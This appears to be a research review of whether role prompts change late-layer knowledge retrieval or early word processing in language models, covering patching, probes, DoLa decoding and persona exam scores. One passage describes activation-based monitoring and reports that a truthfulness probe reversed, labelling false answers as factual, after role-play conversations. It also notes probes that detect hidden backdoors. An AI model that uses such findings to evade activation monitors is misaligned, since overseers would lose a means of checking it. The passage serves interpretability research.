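# Do role prompts change late-layer knowledge retrieval more than early word processing in language models?

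## What a role prompt can change inside a language model

A role prompt is an instruction that tells a language model who to be, such as "You are a scientist" or "You are a helpful assistant". Developers usually put it in the system prompt, the text that comes before the user's message and sets how the model should behave. The persona is the character, job or identity that the instruction assigns. Role prompts change what a model writes, but researchers disagree about what they change inside it. A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, 32 in Meta's Llama-3-8B and 80 in the larger Llama 3.1 70B. In one common view, the early layers process words and grammar, and the late layers retrieve facts. Kang, Yu and Kim (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Occupational Personas on Domain-Specific QA*, suggested from neuron measurements that personas affect late knowledge recall more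 than basic language processing. Other researchers place the effect in the early layers, in the middle layers, or at no fixed depth.

The same study supplies a convenient example. Kang and colleagues took 144 college biology questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, and put them to several models with no role, as a "scientist", as an "artist" and under other personas. One question concerned the Golgi apparatus, the part of a cell that packages proteins. As an artist, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote that its expertise lay in creativity, gave no answer and recommended a scientific expert. Over the full set of questions, two of the models came out like this:

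| Model | Role | Correct | Brings up its role | Gives no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | none | 73.6% | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | scientist | 74.2% | 1.5% | 0.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | artist | 58.6% | 66.9% | 16.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | none | 72.2% | – | – |
| Llama-3-8B | scientist | 72.5% | 43.1% | 1.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | artist | 72.8% | 78.2% | 2.3% |

GPT-3.5 loses fifteen points as an artist. Llama-3-8B loses nothing, although it brings up being an artist in more than three quarters of its answers. (Its scores vary by about three points from run to run, so the small gain in the last row means nothing.)

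### How a token passes through the layers

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Google's Gemma-3-4B-it, for example, has 34 layers and uses vectors of 2,560 numbers. Each layer adds its output to the vector at each token position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) defines the residual stream as this running total and describes it as a channel through which the layers communicate.

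A layer has two parts, attention and an MLP. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out the order of operations for the Llama type of model. If h is the vector that enters the layer, then

- a = Attention(Norm(h)), and the stream becomes h′ = h + a;
- m = MLP(Norm(h′)), and the stream becomes h′ + m, which the next layer receives.

Norm rescales the vector before each part uses it. Attention consists of many heads, which copy information from earlier token positions to the current one. A head compares a "query" from the current token with a "key" from each token it can access, and the better the match, the more of that token's "value" it adds to the current position. The MLP works on one token position at a time, through hidden units called neurons, and researchers often describe it as a store of facts. After the last layer, an output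 head turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and these scores determine the probabilities of the next token. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

### Layer and position

Causal masking lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Because the role text comes before the question, the vectors at "You are an artist" are the same whether the user goes on to ask about the Golgi apparatus or a train timetable. The persona can therefore affect the retrieval of a fact about the Golgi apparatus only at later positions, which are the tokens of the question, the last token of the prompt, and the tokens of the answer as the model writes them. The last prompt token matters particularly because the model produces the first word of the answer from it and, as *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*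 (2026) points out, no earlier position has access to the whole input.

All of these later tokens can attend to the role text at every layer. The model stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in the K/V cache, with a separate set for each layer. An attention head in layer 3 uses the representation of "artist" that enters layer 3, while a head in layer 25 uses one that 24 layers have already processed. So the role can affect how the model processes the question at any layer, and can do so more than once.

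A role prompt's effect therefore has two coordinates, a layer and a token position. *MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) draws the residual stream as a grid with a column for each token and a row for each layer. When a user changes one cell and reruns the model, only cells in later layers, at the same token or later ones, can change.

*As X, Do Y* (Xu, 2026), a study of prompts such as "As Yoda, write a haiku about Monday mornings", shows how much token position matters. Xu measured the shifts in the residual stream caused by the persona alone and by the task alone, added both to a neutral baseline, and substituted the sum for the vector from the full prompt. If persona and task simply add up at that point, the substitution should not change the model's output. Xu measured the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and larger the more they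 differ. In Gemma-2-2B-IT, which has 26 layers, the substitution at layer 6 had almost no effect at any position. At layer 14, the median divergence was 0.371 at the last prompt token, more than seven times the 0.049 at the first generated token.

Xu also subtracted the persona's shift from the last prompt token at layer 14 and had the model generate 80 more tokens. Words typical of the persona still appeared in 15 of 24 continuations, compared with 16 of 24 without the subtraction and 1 of 24 when the prompt contained no persona text. Counting keywords in 24 continuations is a crude test, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference between 15 and 1. The later tokens could still attend to the role text directly. In the reverse experiment, Xu removed the persona text and inserted the vector computed for persona and task, which closed little of the gap to the original behaviour (median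 KL fell from 3.05 to 2.84).

### Patching, probes and early exit

Activation patching replaces an internal activation in one run with the activation from another run, to test whether the output changes to match. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, illustrate it with two landmarks. A researcher saves the model's activations on "The Louvre is in", then runs the model on "The Colosseum is in" with one activation replaced by the saved one, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. With role prompts, the two runs would be the scientist version and the artist version of one question. These line up almost token for token, whereas a prompt with no role is shorter, which makes the comparison harder to set up. Copying from a run that shows the behaviour into one that lacks it tests whether an activation is sufficient to produce the behaviour,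 and copying the other way tests whether it is necessary.

Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a successful patch at a late layer may only reflect processing done in early layers, because an activation copied from layer 20 includes everything that layers 1 to 19 contributed to it. Researchers therefore distinguish a component's direct effect on the output from its indirect effect through later components. Path patching can separate these effects by letting the copied activation reach only one chosen later component.

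A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property from activations. *Undercurrent* (2026), which describes software for running probes on live models, lists properties that earlier work has recovered this way, including whether a model "believes" a statement and whether it has a hidden backdoor. Early exit applies the model's output head to a middle layer to see what the model would predict if it stopped there. DoLa (Decoding by Contrasting Layers) builds on early exit by favouring tokens whose probability rises between an earlier layer and the last.

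Finding information with a probe or an early exit doesn't show that the model uses it. Zahedi and colleagues tested this on Gemma-3-4B-it with questions such as "What is the capital of the state that contains Dallas?" The intermediate step, Texas, was readable both at the city's name and at the position where the answer forms. Swapping the state or country encoded at the city's name could redirect the answer in 92 to 98% of cases, but the model did not use the copy at the answer position. The layer at which a fact appears also depends partly on the readout method. A refined version of early exit, which first corrects for what the remaining layers usually do to a vector, detected answers a layer or two before the plain version did.

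### Three meanings of "changes more"

The claim that a role prompt changes late layers more than early ones most plainly means that the activations under two roles lie further apart in the late layers. This distance is easy to misread because activation vectors get longer with depth as each layer adds to the sum. *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks* (2026) reports that vectors in ordinary models can be up to 120 times as long as those in versions built to avoid the growth. The raw gap between "scientist" and "artist" can therefore widen in later layers just because all the vectors are longer there. Relative to vector length, the trend can reverse. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that what a layer adds, as a fraction of the vector it adds to, drops sharply around the middle of the 80 layers and recovers only in the last few.

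A second reading concerns cause, meaning how much of the changed answer a layer accounts for. A small change inside the model can have a large effect on its answer. Zahedi and colleagues shifted the activation vector at a country's name by a few percent of its length, in a direction that represents another country. At layer 20 of 34, this made the model name the other country's capital in 73% of cases, while a random shift of the same size did so in at most 1%.

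Large differences in late layers can also have very little effect on the answer. Csordás and colleagues skipped single layers at earlier tokens in Llama 3.1 70B and measured the effect on later tokens. Skipping a layer in the second half of the model had little effect, except for a few at the very top, though the same layers were important for the prediction made at their own position. They used ten school mathematics problems, so the pattern may not hold for every kind of text. If it holds for biology questions, a large difference between the scientist and artist roles at layer 70, measured on the word "Golgi" in the question, would have almost no effect on the answer.

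Causal share can also be misleading when it is measured by swapping the vectors of the role words before the first layer. This swap is equivalent to rewriting the prompt, so it transfers the whole role effect by construction. A complete effect therefore shows only where the role enters the model, which is already known.

The remaining reading concerns content, meaning whether the model retrieves a different fact or retrieves the same one and words its answer differently. Accuracy scores don't separate these two cases. GPT-3.5 scored fifteen points lower when playing an artist than with no role, but it gave no answer in 16.7% of cases. About 70% of the answers it did give were correct, not far below its usual 73.6%. If the questions it declined were of ordinary difficulty, refusals account for about twelve of the fifteen points. Most of the drop could then come from the model playing someone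 who would not know the answer, while its knowledge of biology stayed more or less intact. Kang and colleagues instead interpret the drop as a limit on the model's ability to explore and apply what it has learned.

The three readings can lead to three different answers for the same question. Suppose Llama-3-8B correctly names the Golgi apparatus in both the scientist and artist roles, but begins its answer as an artist with "As an artist". Because the first words differ, the vectors at the last prompt token must differ enough by layer 32 to produce them, so measuring the size of the change would point to the late layers. Patching might trace the difference to heads around layer 14 that copy "artist" forward from the role text, which would place the cause in the middle layers. The retrieved fact, however, is the same in both roles and has not changed at any depth.

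### Who needs the answer

Role effects matter to people who monitor models by reading their activations. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes for Anthropic's interpretability team that methods that inspect activations directly are more urgent because newer models do more of their thinking without putting it into words. A probe can detect a problem before the model writes anything, but it can fail when the model takes on a role. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a classifier on Gemma 3 27B to separate true from false answers, then replayed role-play conversations to the model, including one in which an AI comes to describe itself as a god. The classifier still worked on general science questions, but on questions about the subject of the role-play it reversed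 and labeled false answers as factual. The reversal appeared about a third of the way through the 62 layers, as soon as the classifier could read factuality reliably, and persisted in later layers, so placing a probe in the middle layers would not have avoided it here. These were extended conversations, though, and a one-line role prompt may do much less. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes struggle with long and multi-turn input in any case.

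The question also matters to anyone who writes "You are an experienced cardiologist" in the hope of getting better medical answers. Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, tried personas on 2,410 factual questions with four families of models and found no improvement over a prompt without one. Xiao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?*, had GPT-4o mini answer 1,140 open-ended questions and another model grade the answers out of five. With the best-matched expert role, depth of expertise rose from 3.64 to 3.92 and clarity fell from 4.90 to 4.55, while accuracy barely changed (4.05 to 4.01). Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, report that accuracy on MMLU fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a short persona and to 66.3% with a long one. They tentatively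 suggest that a persona switches on instruction-following at the expense of factual recall. Exam scores alone cannot test this explanation, because it concerns what happens inside the model. If roles do affect retrieval, a well-chosen expert role might bring up facts that a plain prompt misses, but if they affect only the wording, the answer will sound more like a cardiologist's without containing better medical information.

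## Contrasting layers at decoding time and the idea that facts come late

The view that facts enter in the late layers owes much to *DoLa* (Chuang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), which proposed contrasting layers during decoding to make language models more factual. Later papers often cite it as evidence that early layers process words and late layers supply facts, and Kang and colleagues cite it in their neuron study of personas.

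Chuang and colleagues were more careful. They took the division from earlier research, mostly on BERT, an older model that reads text in both directions. They wrote that this research had "loosely shown" that early layers hold lower-level information such as parts of speech and later layers hold more of the meaning. DoLa tries to exploit this division, but its success supports the division only if nothing else explains that success.

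### How DoLa chooses a token

Ordinary decoding uses the prediction of the last layer alone. DoLa adds a second prediction from inside the model and works in four steps:

- **Early exit.** The output head φ turns the vector after layer j into a distribution over the next token, q_j = softmax(φ(h_j)). The last layer, N, gives the usual distribution q_N.
- **Choice of the earlier layer.** For each candidate layer, DoLa computes the Jensen-Shannon divergence between q_j and q_N, and picks the layer M where it is largest. This divergence is ½KL(q_j‖A) + ½KL(q_N‖A), where A is the average of the two distributions. It is zero when they are identical and can never exceed ln 2, about 0.69. Chuang and colleagues call M the "premature" layer.
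- **Cut-off.** DoLa keeps only tokens whose last-layer probability is at least α times that of the top token, with α = 0.1.
- **Score.** Each surviving token x gets the score log(q_N(x) / q_M(x)), and a softmax over these scores gives the new probabilities.

Chuang and colleagues illustrate the idea with the capital of Washington State, which is Olympia, although Seattle is better known. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the earlier layer gives Olympia a probability of 0.05 and Seattle 0.50, and the last layer gives them 0.30 and 0.40. Ordinary decoding would output Seattle. DoLa scores Olympia at ln(0.30/0.05), about 1.79, and Seattle at ln(0.40/0.50), about −0.22. If no other token passes the cut-off, the softmax turns these scores into probabilities of 0.88 for Olympia and 0.12 for Seattle.

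DoLa needs the cut-off because a ratio can be large when both probabilities are tiny. If Tacoma rose from 0.0005 to 0.02 in the same invented example, its log ratio would be 3.69, higher than Olympia's. The cut-off here is 0.1 × 0.40 = 0.04, so DoLa discards Tacoma. The cut-off also protects words that are easy to predict. A word with a probability of 0.95 in both layers scores about zero, and without the cut-off almost any unlikely word whose probability rose between the layers would overtake it.

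### Which words settle late

To motivate the method, Chuang and colleagues plotted how much the early-exit predictions diverged from the final one for each word of an answer by LLaMA-7B, which has 32 layers. The answer was to a question about the first Nigerian to win the Nobel Prize. For "Wole Soyinka" and "1986", the predictions still differed strongly from the final one in the last few layers. For words such as "was" and "the", and for phrases copied from the question, the difference was very small from the middle layers on.

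They then ran LLaMA-7B on about 3,250 examples from a dataset with labelled names and recorded which layer diverged most from the last. For tokens outside names, this was layer 0 (the word embedding, before any layer has acted) in 76% of cases and layer 20 or later in 22%. For tokens in names, it was layer 0 in 36% of cases and layer 20 or later in 59%. The model was run on existing text, so it may sometimes have predicted a name where the text had an ordinary word, which makes the comparison slightly less precise.

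The pattern concerns the words a model is about to write. We can learn little about how the early layers process the words of the question from the fact that the model settles on "the" as the next word of its answer by the middle layers. A role prompt is supposed to leave the processing of the question's words unchanged.

Names are also harder to predict than function words, so the pattern could reflect difficulty instead of factual content. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) helps separate the two by tracing predictions through four models, including Llama3-8B, with a corrected form of early exit. Function words and punctuation again settled earlier than nouns and verbs. But when a fact took several tokens, the first token settled late and the rest much earlier. For example, when "New York City" completes "The Statue of Liberty is located in", "York" is as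 much a part of the fact as "New" but is far easier to guess once "New" is there. How late a token settles therefore seems to depend at least as much on difficulty as on factual content.

False answers also settle in the late layers, so a late jump in probability is no sign that the model has retrieved a true fact. *The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared right and wrong answers that a model gave with at least 95% confidence. For both, the gap between the scores of the top two tokens in Mistral-7B stayed below 0.3 up to layer 26 of 32, then passed 4 within three layers.

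Words can also rise late when the model isn't recalling them from memory. In *Enhancing Instruction-Following Capabilities in Seq2Seq Models*, Sun, Yong and colleagues (2025) applied DoLa to FLAN-T5, a family of models with a separate encoder for the input. In one example, the instructions required the word "lacking". It ranked 3,992nd at layer 12 of the 24-layer decoder, 180th at layer 22 and fifth at the final layer, and DoLa raised it to first. An artist persona's "As an artist" might rise late in the same way, and in that case DoLa could not distinguish it from a fact. However, this is one example from an unusual architecture, and Sun and colleagues found that predictions from FLAN-T5's intermediate layers fluctuate considerably.

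### Scores on old and new models

Chuang and colleagues tested DoLa on four sizes of the original LLaMA, from 7 to 65 billion parameters. The benchmarks included TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, and FACTOR, in which a model must prefer the one factually correct continuation of a text among four. DoLa raised LLaMA-7B's score on multiple-choice TruthfulQA from 25.6 to 32.2%, and its FACTOR score by almost four points. Across the four sizes, the share of free-form TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative rose by 12 to 17 percentage points. DoLa increased the time per token by only 1 to 8%.

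The free-form gains need some care. LLaMA-33B showed the largest, from 31.7 to 49.1%, yet its share of truthful answers fell from 62.5 to 56.4%. The benchmark counts "I have no comment" as truthful but uninformative, and with DoLa the model gave that reply in 8% of cases instead of 38%. So for this model the improvement came from answering more often. (GPT-3.5's drop as an artist had a similar source in the opposite direction.)

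DoLa's results on newer models are mixed. *Attention-Guided Layer Selection for Contrastive Decoding in Large Language Models* (Sakai, Kertkeidkachorn and Shirai, 2026) retested DoLa on ten models, mostly base models, which have had no training to follow instructions. *LayerCake* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) and *PruneCD* (Yu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used DoLa as a baseline for their own methods. The table gives the percentage of questions on which the model scored the right option highest.

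| Tested by | Model | TruthfulQA, ordinary | TruthfulQA, DoLa | FACTOR, ordinary | FACTOR, DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chuang and colleagues | LLaMA-7B | 25.6 | 32.2 | 58.6 | 62.2 |
| Sakai and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 31.6 | 35.6 | 63.9 | 67.4 |
| Sakai and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | 27.1 | 34.3 | 52.4 | 40.4 |
| Wu and colleagues | Llama 3 8B | 34.7 | 34.2 | 67.0 | 55.5 |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 38.6 | 38.7 | – | – |
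| Yu and colleagues | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 47.1 | 44.3 | – | – |

(The FACTOR scores are for Wikipedia texts, except those of Wu and colleagues, who used a small set of 236 expert questions.)

The four-point gain on the base version of Llama-3.1-8B disappears on the instruction-tuned version. Different teams ran the two tests, so some of the gap may come from their set-ups. But other tests on instruction-tuned models also found little or no benefit. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Yu and colleagues found almost no change on trivia questions (67.0 to 67.3%) and a loss of two points on questions that need several steps of reasoning. On LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, Huang and colleagues found that DoLa removed only 27 of 324 confident errors. In the three larger FLAN-T5 models that Sun and colleagues tested, DoLa lowered accuracy at following instructions or left it about the same. *How Contrastive Decoding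 Enhances Large Audio Language Models* (2026) also reports inconsistent results on models that take sound as input. DoLa is weakest on instruction-tuned models, which matter most here because they are the ones people mostly give roles to.

Its successors do better without relying on a gap between early word processing and late fact retrieval. LayerCake disrupts the model's processing and then favours tokens that become less likely under this disruption. It blocks attention to punctuation in layers 0 to 4 of a 32-layer model and to content words in layers 5 to 16. When it blocked only content words, in layers 5 to 16, LLaMA 2-7B scored 37.7% on TruthfulQA, against 34.2% with ordinary decoding. Blocking them in layers 17 to 27 or 28 to 31 instead lowered the score to about 29%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model connects the question to its meaning in layers 5 to 16, in the first half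 of the network.

PruneCD contrasts the full model with a copy that skips a few layers. Yu and colleagues removed one layer at a time and chose to skip the ones whose removal lowered TruthfulQA accuracy most, after excluding the layers that matter most for fluent text. In one of their set-ups for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the chosen layers were 6, 7, 9 and 12 of 32, all in the early or middle third. Removing an early layer also disturbs every layer after it, so this does not show that facts sit in layers 6 to 12. Still, the search was for "factual" layers, so the result fits poorly with the idea that facts come late.

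### Where DoLa's gain comes from

DoLa picks its earlier layer from a limited band of layers. Chuang and colleagues divided each model into two to four such bands and used held-out questions to choose one band per task. On TruthfulQA, the best band was always the last, which was layers 16 to 31 of 32 in LLaMA-7B and layers 60 to 79 of 80 in LLaMA-65B. In LLaMA-65B, DoLa was therefore contrasting one late layer with another, so the gain did not come from removing early word processing from late facts.

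Chuang and colleagues also tried a simpler version that used the same contrast layer for every token. In LLaMA-7B, layer 30 of 32 worked best and scored 34.5% on TruthfulQA, against 32.2% for the full method. This result depended on what changed in the last two layers. In LLaMA-13B, the best fixed layer was also two before the end, at layer 38 of 40.

On FACTOR and on reasoning tasks, the lowest band worked best instead. Chuang and colleagues attribute this to FACTOR's long sentences, which contain many ordinary words, for which an early layer makes a better contrast. That may be right, but the same band also worked best on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, so the advantage of early layers there was not specific to facts. The TruthfulQA result also does not carry over to newer models, since the lower half worked best on Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B when Sakai and colleagues repeated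 the selection.

Contrasting with layer 0, the word embedding, worked nearly as well on TruthfulQA as the full DoLa method. LLaMA-7B's score on the measure that gives credit for probability on any true answer rose from 40.6 to 63.8 with DoLa and to 61.7 with layer 0 as the contrast. The embedding at the current position encodes only the current word and not the question, so subtracting its prediction cannot isolate what the late layers add to the early ones.

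Part of the gain also comes from the way Chuang and colleagues score multiple-choice answers. Leaving out the final softmax, which they did only for this benchmark, accounts for half of the rise from 40.6 to 63.8. The cut-off also affects the results, because an answer option's score is the sum of its tokens' scores and each token below the cut-off contributes −1,000. An option with one more such token than its rival will therefore almost always lose, whatever the contrast between layers. Since the cut-off uses only the last layer's probabilities, applying it without the contrast would show how much of the improvement comes from contrasting layers.

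The rule for picking the layer is meant to find the point before a sudden change for each token, but it seems to do less than that. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Yu and colleagues found that it consistently picked the lowest layer available, which was 16 in the upper half and 0 in the lower half. Sakai and colleagues saw the same tendency on LLaMA-7B, where the rule picked layer 16 for over 80% of TruthfulQA tokens. Yu and colleagues also plotted the divergence for an answer about why matadors wave red capes. Like the Wole Soyinka example, it is only a single sentence, but its function words "to" and "into" were still changing at layer 26 of 32, so they had not settled by the middle of that model.

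### What early exit can read

These comparisons all assume that the output head can decode an earlier layer. The head was trained to decode only the last layer, and an earlier layer may represent the same information in a different form. Yu and colleagues tested this assumption on 1,000 trivia questions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They measured entropy, which is low when a distribution favours a few tokens and highest when all are equally likely. Average entropy was 1.37 at the last layer and 11.75 at the earlier layer DoLa used. The maximum for the model's vocabulary is ln(128,256), or about 11.76, so the earlier layer's predictions were almost uniform. On average, fewer than one of its top 25 tokens was also in the last layer's top 25.

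If q_M gives every token the same probability, then log(q_N/q_M) equals log q_N plus a constant, which the softmax removes. DoLa's output is then the last layer's own distribution, minus the tokens below the cut-off. This would explain why DoLa barely changed that model's trivia scores.

A layer may hold useful information even if its prediction is flat. When Yu and colleagues also let the model skip eight layers after the exit point and run the rest as usual, entropy was 2.27 and about 15 of the top 25 tokens matched. The remaining layers evidently used information that the output head failed to decode.

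Researchers correct for this in two main ways. The tuned lens, which Gupta and colleagues used, changes the readout to φ(A_j h_j + b_j), where the matrix A_j and the vector b_j are trained for each layer to bring the prediction as close as possible to the final one. The other method multiplies h_j by a matrix J_j, the average effect of a small change at layer j on the last layer's vector. *Silent Dissent* (2026) applies the second method to several models and refits the matrices for Gemma, because the available ones came from the base model. Anyone studying role prompts on instruction-tuned models would have to check for the same mismatch.

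Gupta and colleagues tested whether the tuned lens matches what a model does. At the position where the answer forms, they replaced the vector from a multiple-choice question with one from a sentiment question. The model still answered with a letter after a swap in an early layer, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a swap in a later layer. The change in answers came at about the depth where the tuned lens showed the valid options reaching the top ranks.

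The corrected readout has its own bias toward common tokens in the earliest layers. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions at layer 1 were among the ten most common tokens, compared with about a third at the final layer. Gupta and colleagues interpret these as statistical guesses that later layers refine, and report supporting control experiments. A translator that has learned to imitate final predictions would also predict common words when a vector contains little information about the next word. Under either explanation, a top prediction of "the" at layer 1 is a poor measure of how the model processes words.

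### How layer contrast could test a role

Chuang and colleagues did not compare roles. Their divergence profile could still serve for such a test, and no published experiment appears to have used it in this way. The researcher would put the same question to a model with a role and without one, and supply the same opening to the answer, such as "The organelle is the". The next token should then begin the word "Golgi" under both prompts. At that position, two quantities are of interest for each layer j:

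- D_j, the divergence between layer j and the last layer, computed separately for each prompt. This is DoLa's own profile, and it shows when the prediction settles.
- R_j, the divergence between the two prompts' predictions at the same layer. This shows how far the role has moved the prediction by that depth.

*Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, describes several that contrast a model's output with and without a piece of context. R_j makes that comparison at every layer instead of only at the end.

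The control would be a neutral sentence of the same length as the role, because any added text changes the predictions a little. If roles act mainly on late retrieval, R_j should stay near the control's level until the last third of the layers, then rise, and rise more for "Golgi" than for a function word. If they act on early word processing, R_j should exceed the control's level from the first layers. If a role changes only what the model will say or withhold, R_j should stay low at "Golgi" in every layer but be large at the start of a free-form answer.

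Plain early exit would bias the test towards the late view. In the early layers, predictions under both prompts would be nearly uniform, so R_j would be close to zero even if the role had changed the vectors there, and D_j would be close to its ceiling of 0.69 under both prompts. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) gives an example. The study tracked a word's early-exit probability in a 28-layer model with and without an instruction not to use that word. The probability was near zero up to layer 21 in both conditions, and the curves separated only in layers 22 to 27. The instruction may well act that late, but a readout near zero in both conditions could not have shown an earlier effect.

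The closest existing experiment on personas suggests that the answer can depend on the measure. *Bridging Mechanistic Interpretability and Prompt Engineering with Gradient Ascent* (2026) used an automatic search to find prompts that control a model's persona. The distance between activation vectors showed an effect that began in the early layers and grew with depth. With early exit, however, the model's preference between two answers stayed neutral through the layers for one type of prompt and dropped sharply in the middle layers for the other. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (2026) also tracks two answers through the layers, the correct one and one suggested by a medical student or a senior doctor, but the persona there belongs to the person making the suggestion, not to the model.

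Even with a good readout, the profile would show when a prediction changes, but the researcher would still need activation patching to find which layer caused the change.

The test should also use the first token of the fact itself, rather than the letter that answers a multiple-choice question in an exam such as MMLU. Gupta and colleagues found that models bring the valid letters to the top of their predictions in the first half of their layers and choose between them in the second. A role's effect on the letter would therefore appear late whether the role had changed the model's knowledge of biology or only its preference for option B.

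## The neuron study that places role effects in the late layers

Kang and colleagues mostly studied exam scores, and the measurements behind the late-layer view take up a small part of their paper. They asked whether a role helps a model answer science questions, and whether a profession such as "scientist" works better than a personality such as "scientific person". They then examined the neurons of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which has 32 layers, for possible reasons the scores differed.

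### Professions, personalities and exam scores

The personalities come from John Holland's theory of careers, which sorts people into six types: realistic, investigative, artistic, social, enterprising and conventional. Kang and colleagues assigned each type in a brief form ("artistic person") and in a long form that added Holland's own description, including strengths and weaknesses. With "scientific person" and five professions (scientist, biologist, chemist, physicist and artist), this made 18 personas. Each persona answered the MMLU questions in college biology (144), chemistry (100) and physics (102). The nine runs per subject combined three wordings of the system prompt with three random seeds. The user's message asked the model to show its work and give the letter of its answer in the last sentence.

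Kang and colleagues adapted their three prompt wordings from *Bias Runs Deep* (2023), a study of 19 personas on 24 datasets that treated refusals to answer as an explicit sign of bias. All three wordings ask the model to adopt more than a persona's style. One reads, "Your responses should closely mirror the knowledge and abilities of this persona." A model that follows this instruction as an artist ought to do badly at physics, so a low score may partly result from the model doing what it was told.

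Besides accuracy, Kang and colleagues report a confession rate, the share of answers that begin with a phrase such as "As an artist", and an abstention rate, the share that begin this way and then give no answer. Their formula for the confession rate counts only admissions of a limitation, but they note that Llama-3-8B mostly wrote "As a [persona], I will answer" and admitted nothing. The table gives the physics results. Its last column divides accuracy by the share of questions the model did not decline.

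| Model | Role | Correct | Confession | Abstention | Correct when it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | none | 54.25% | – | – | – |
| GPT-3.5 | physicist | 50.54% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 50.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | chemist | 42.48% | 11.11% | 4.03% | 44.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | artistic person | 39.65% | 63.51% | 16.01% | 47.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | artist | 28.22% | 66.67% | 40.41% | 47.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | none | 48.37% | – | – | – |
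| Llama-3-8B | physicist | 49.02% | 11.22% | 0.76% | 49.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | chemist | 49.46% | 35.95% | 1.09% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | artistic person | 46.84% | 57.19% | 2.72% | 48.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | artist | 44.12% | 66.56% | 2.61% | 45.3% |

GPT-3.5's accuracy falls 26 points in the artist role. As in biology, refusals can account for most of the drop, since declining 40% of the questions at random would lower accuracy by 22 points. Refusals also account for the 11-point gap between "artist" and "artistic person", because GPT-3.5 is right about 47% of the time in both roles when it answers. Kang and colleagues took the gap as a sign that the model distinguishes a profession from a personality. It may do so, but the distinction affects how often it declines rather than how accurately it answers.

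Refusals don't explain everything. As a chemist, GPT-3.5 loses almost 12 points in physics while declining only 4% of the questions. That score has a standard deviation of about seven points across the nine runs, and the artist's has one of almost 14. Kang and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from its choice of tokens, so the spread probably comes mainly from the three wordings. (They give two different chemistry scores for GPT-3.5 as an artist, which makes physics the safer example.)

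Llama-3-8B's loss in the artist role is about four of the 102 physics questions. Its gains are also hard to interpret. In biology, it scores 72.2% with no role and 75.3% as a biologist, but it does almost as well as a physicist (75.1%), a chemist (74.9%) or a "realistic person" (74.7%). The gain therefore had little to do with matching the role to the subject, although Kang and colleagues suggest that a matching profession helps the model use its knowledge of the field. Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Playing Pretend*, also found no reliable gain in accuracy from expert roles.

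The effect varies considerably between models. GPT-4o mini almost never refuses to answer, yet its physics score still falls from 89.9 to 85.2% when it is prompted as an artist. In Llama-3-70B, the long description of the realistic type cuts the biology score from 71.5 to 46.8%, with practically no refusals, while the brief form lowers it by only about five points. Kang and colleagues had compressed this model's weights to 8 bits, and they blame the compression for a baseline below that of the 8B model. The large drop may therefore be due more to the compression than to the personality prompt.

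The neuron analysis used the model whose scores had barely changed under role prompts. The result that most needs explaining is the large drop in GPT-3.5's scores when it was prompted to act as an artist, but outsiders cannot inspect GPT-3.5's neurons.

### From one neuron to one number per layer

The measure comes from *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which used it to find neurons that matter for particular languages. It is how much an MLP's output changes when a researcher switches off one neuron.

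In a Llama model, let x be the vector that enters the MLP at one token. Neuron k computes an activation h_k = SiLU(g_k·x) × (u_k·x), where g_k and u_k are its two sets of input weights and SiLU is a smooth function that shrinks negative numbers towards zero. The neuron then adds h_k times its output weights, the vector w_k, to the MLP's output, which is the sum of h_k w_k over all neurons. Without neuron k, the output lacks exactly that one term. This leads to three quantities:

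- The importance of neuron k is the length of the missing term, I_k = ‖h_k w_k‖ = |h_k| × ‖w_k‖.
- The contribution of layer l is the sum over its neurons, C(l) = Σ I_k.
- The effect of a role at layer l is P(l) = ln C_role(l) − ln C_none(l).

The output weights are the same for every prompt, so only the size of the activations can change the result. A value of 0 means the role doesn't change the layer's total, and −0.1 means the role lowers it by about 10%.

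P(l) avoids the simplest bias towards late layers because it is the logarithm of a ratio, which cancels any growth in MLP output length that both prompts share. Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, found that this length grows with depth and peaks in the final layers in all 11 models they measured, from the GPT-2, Pythia and Phi families.

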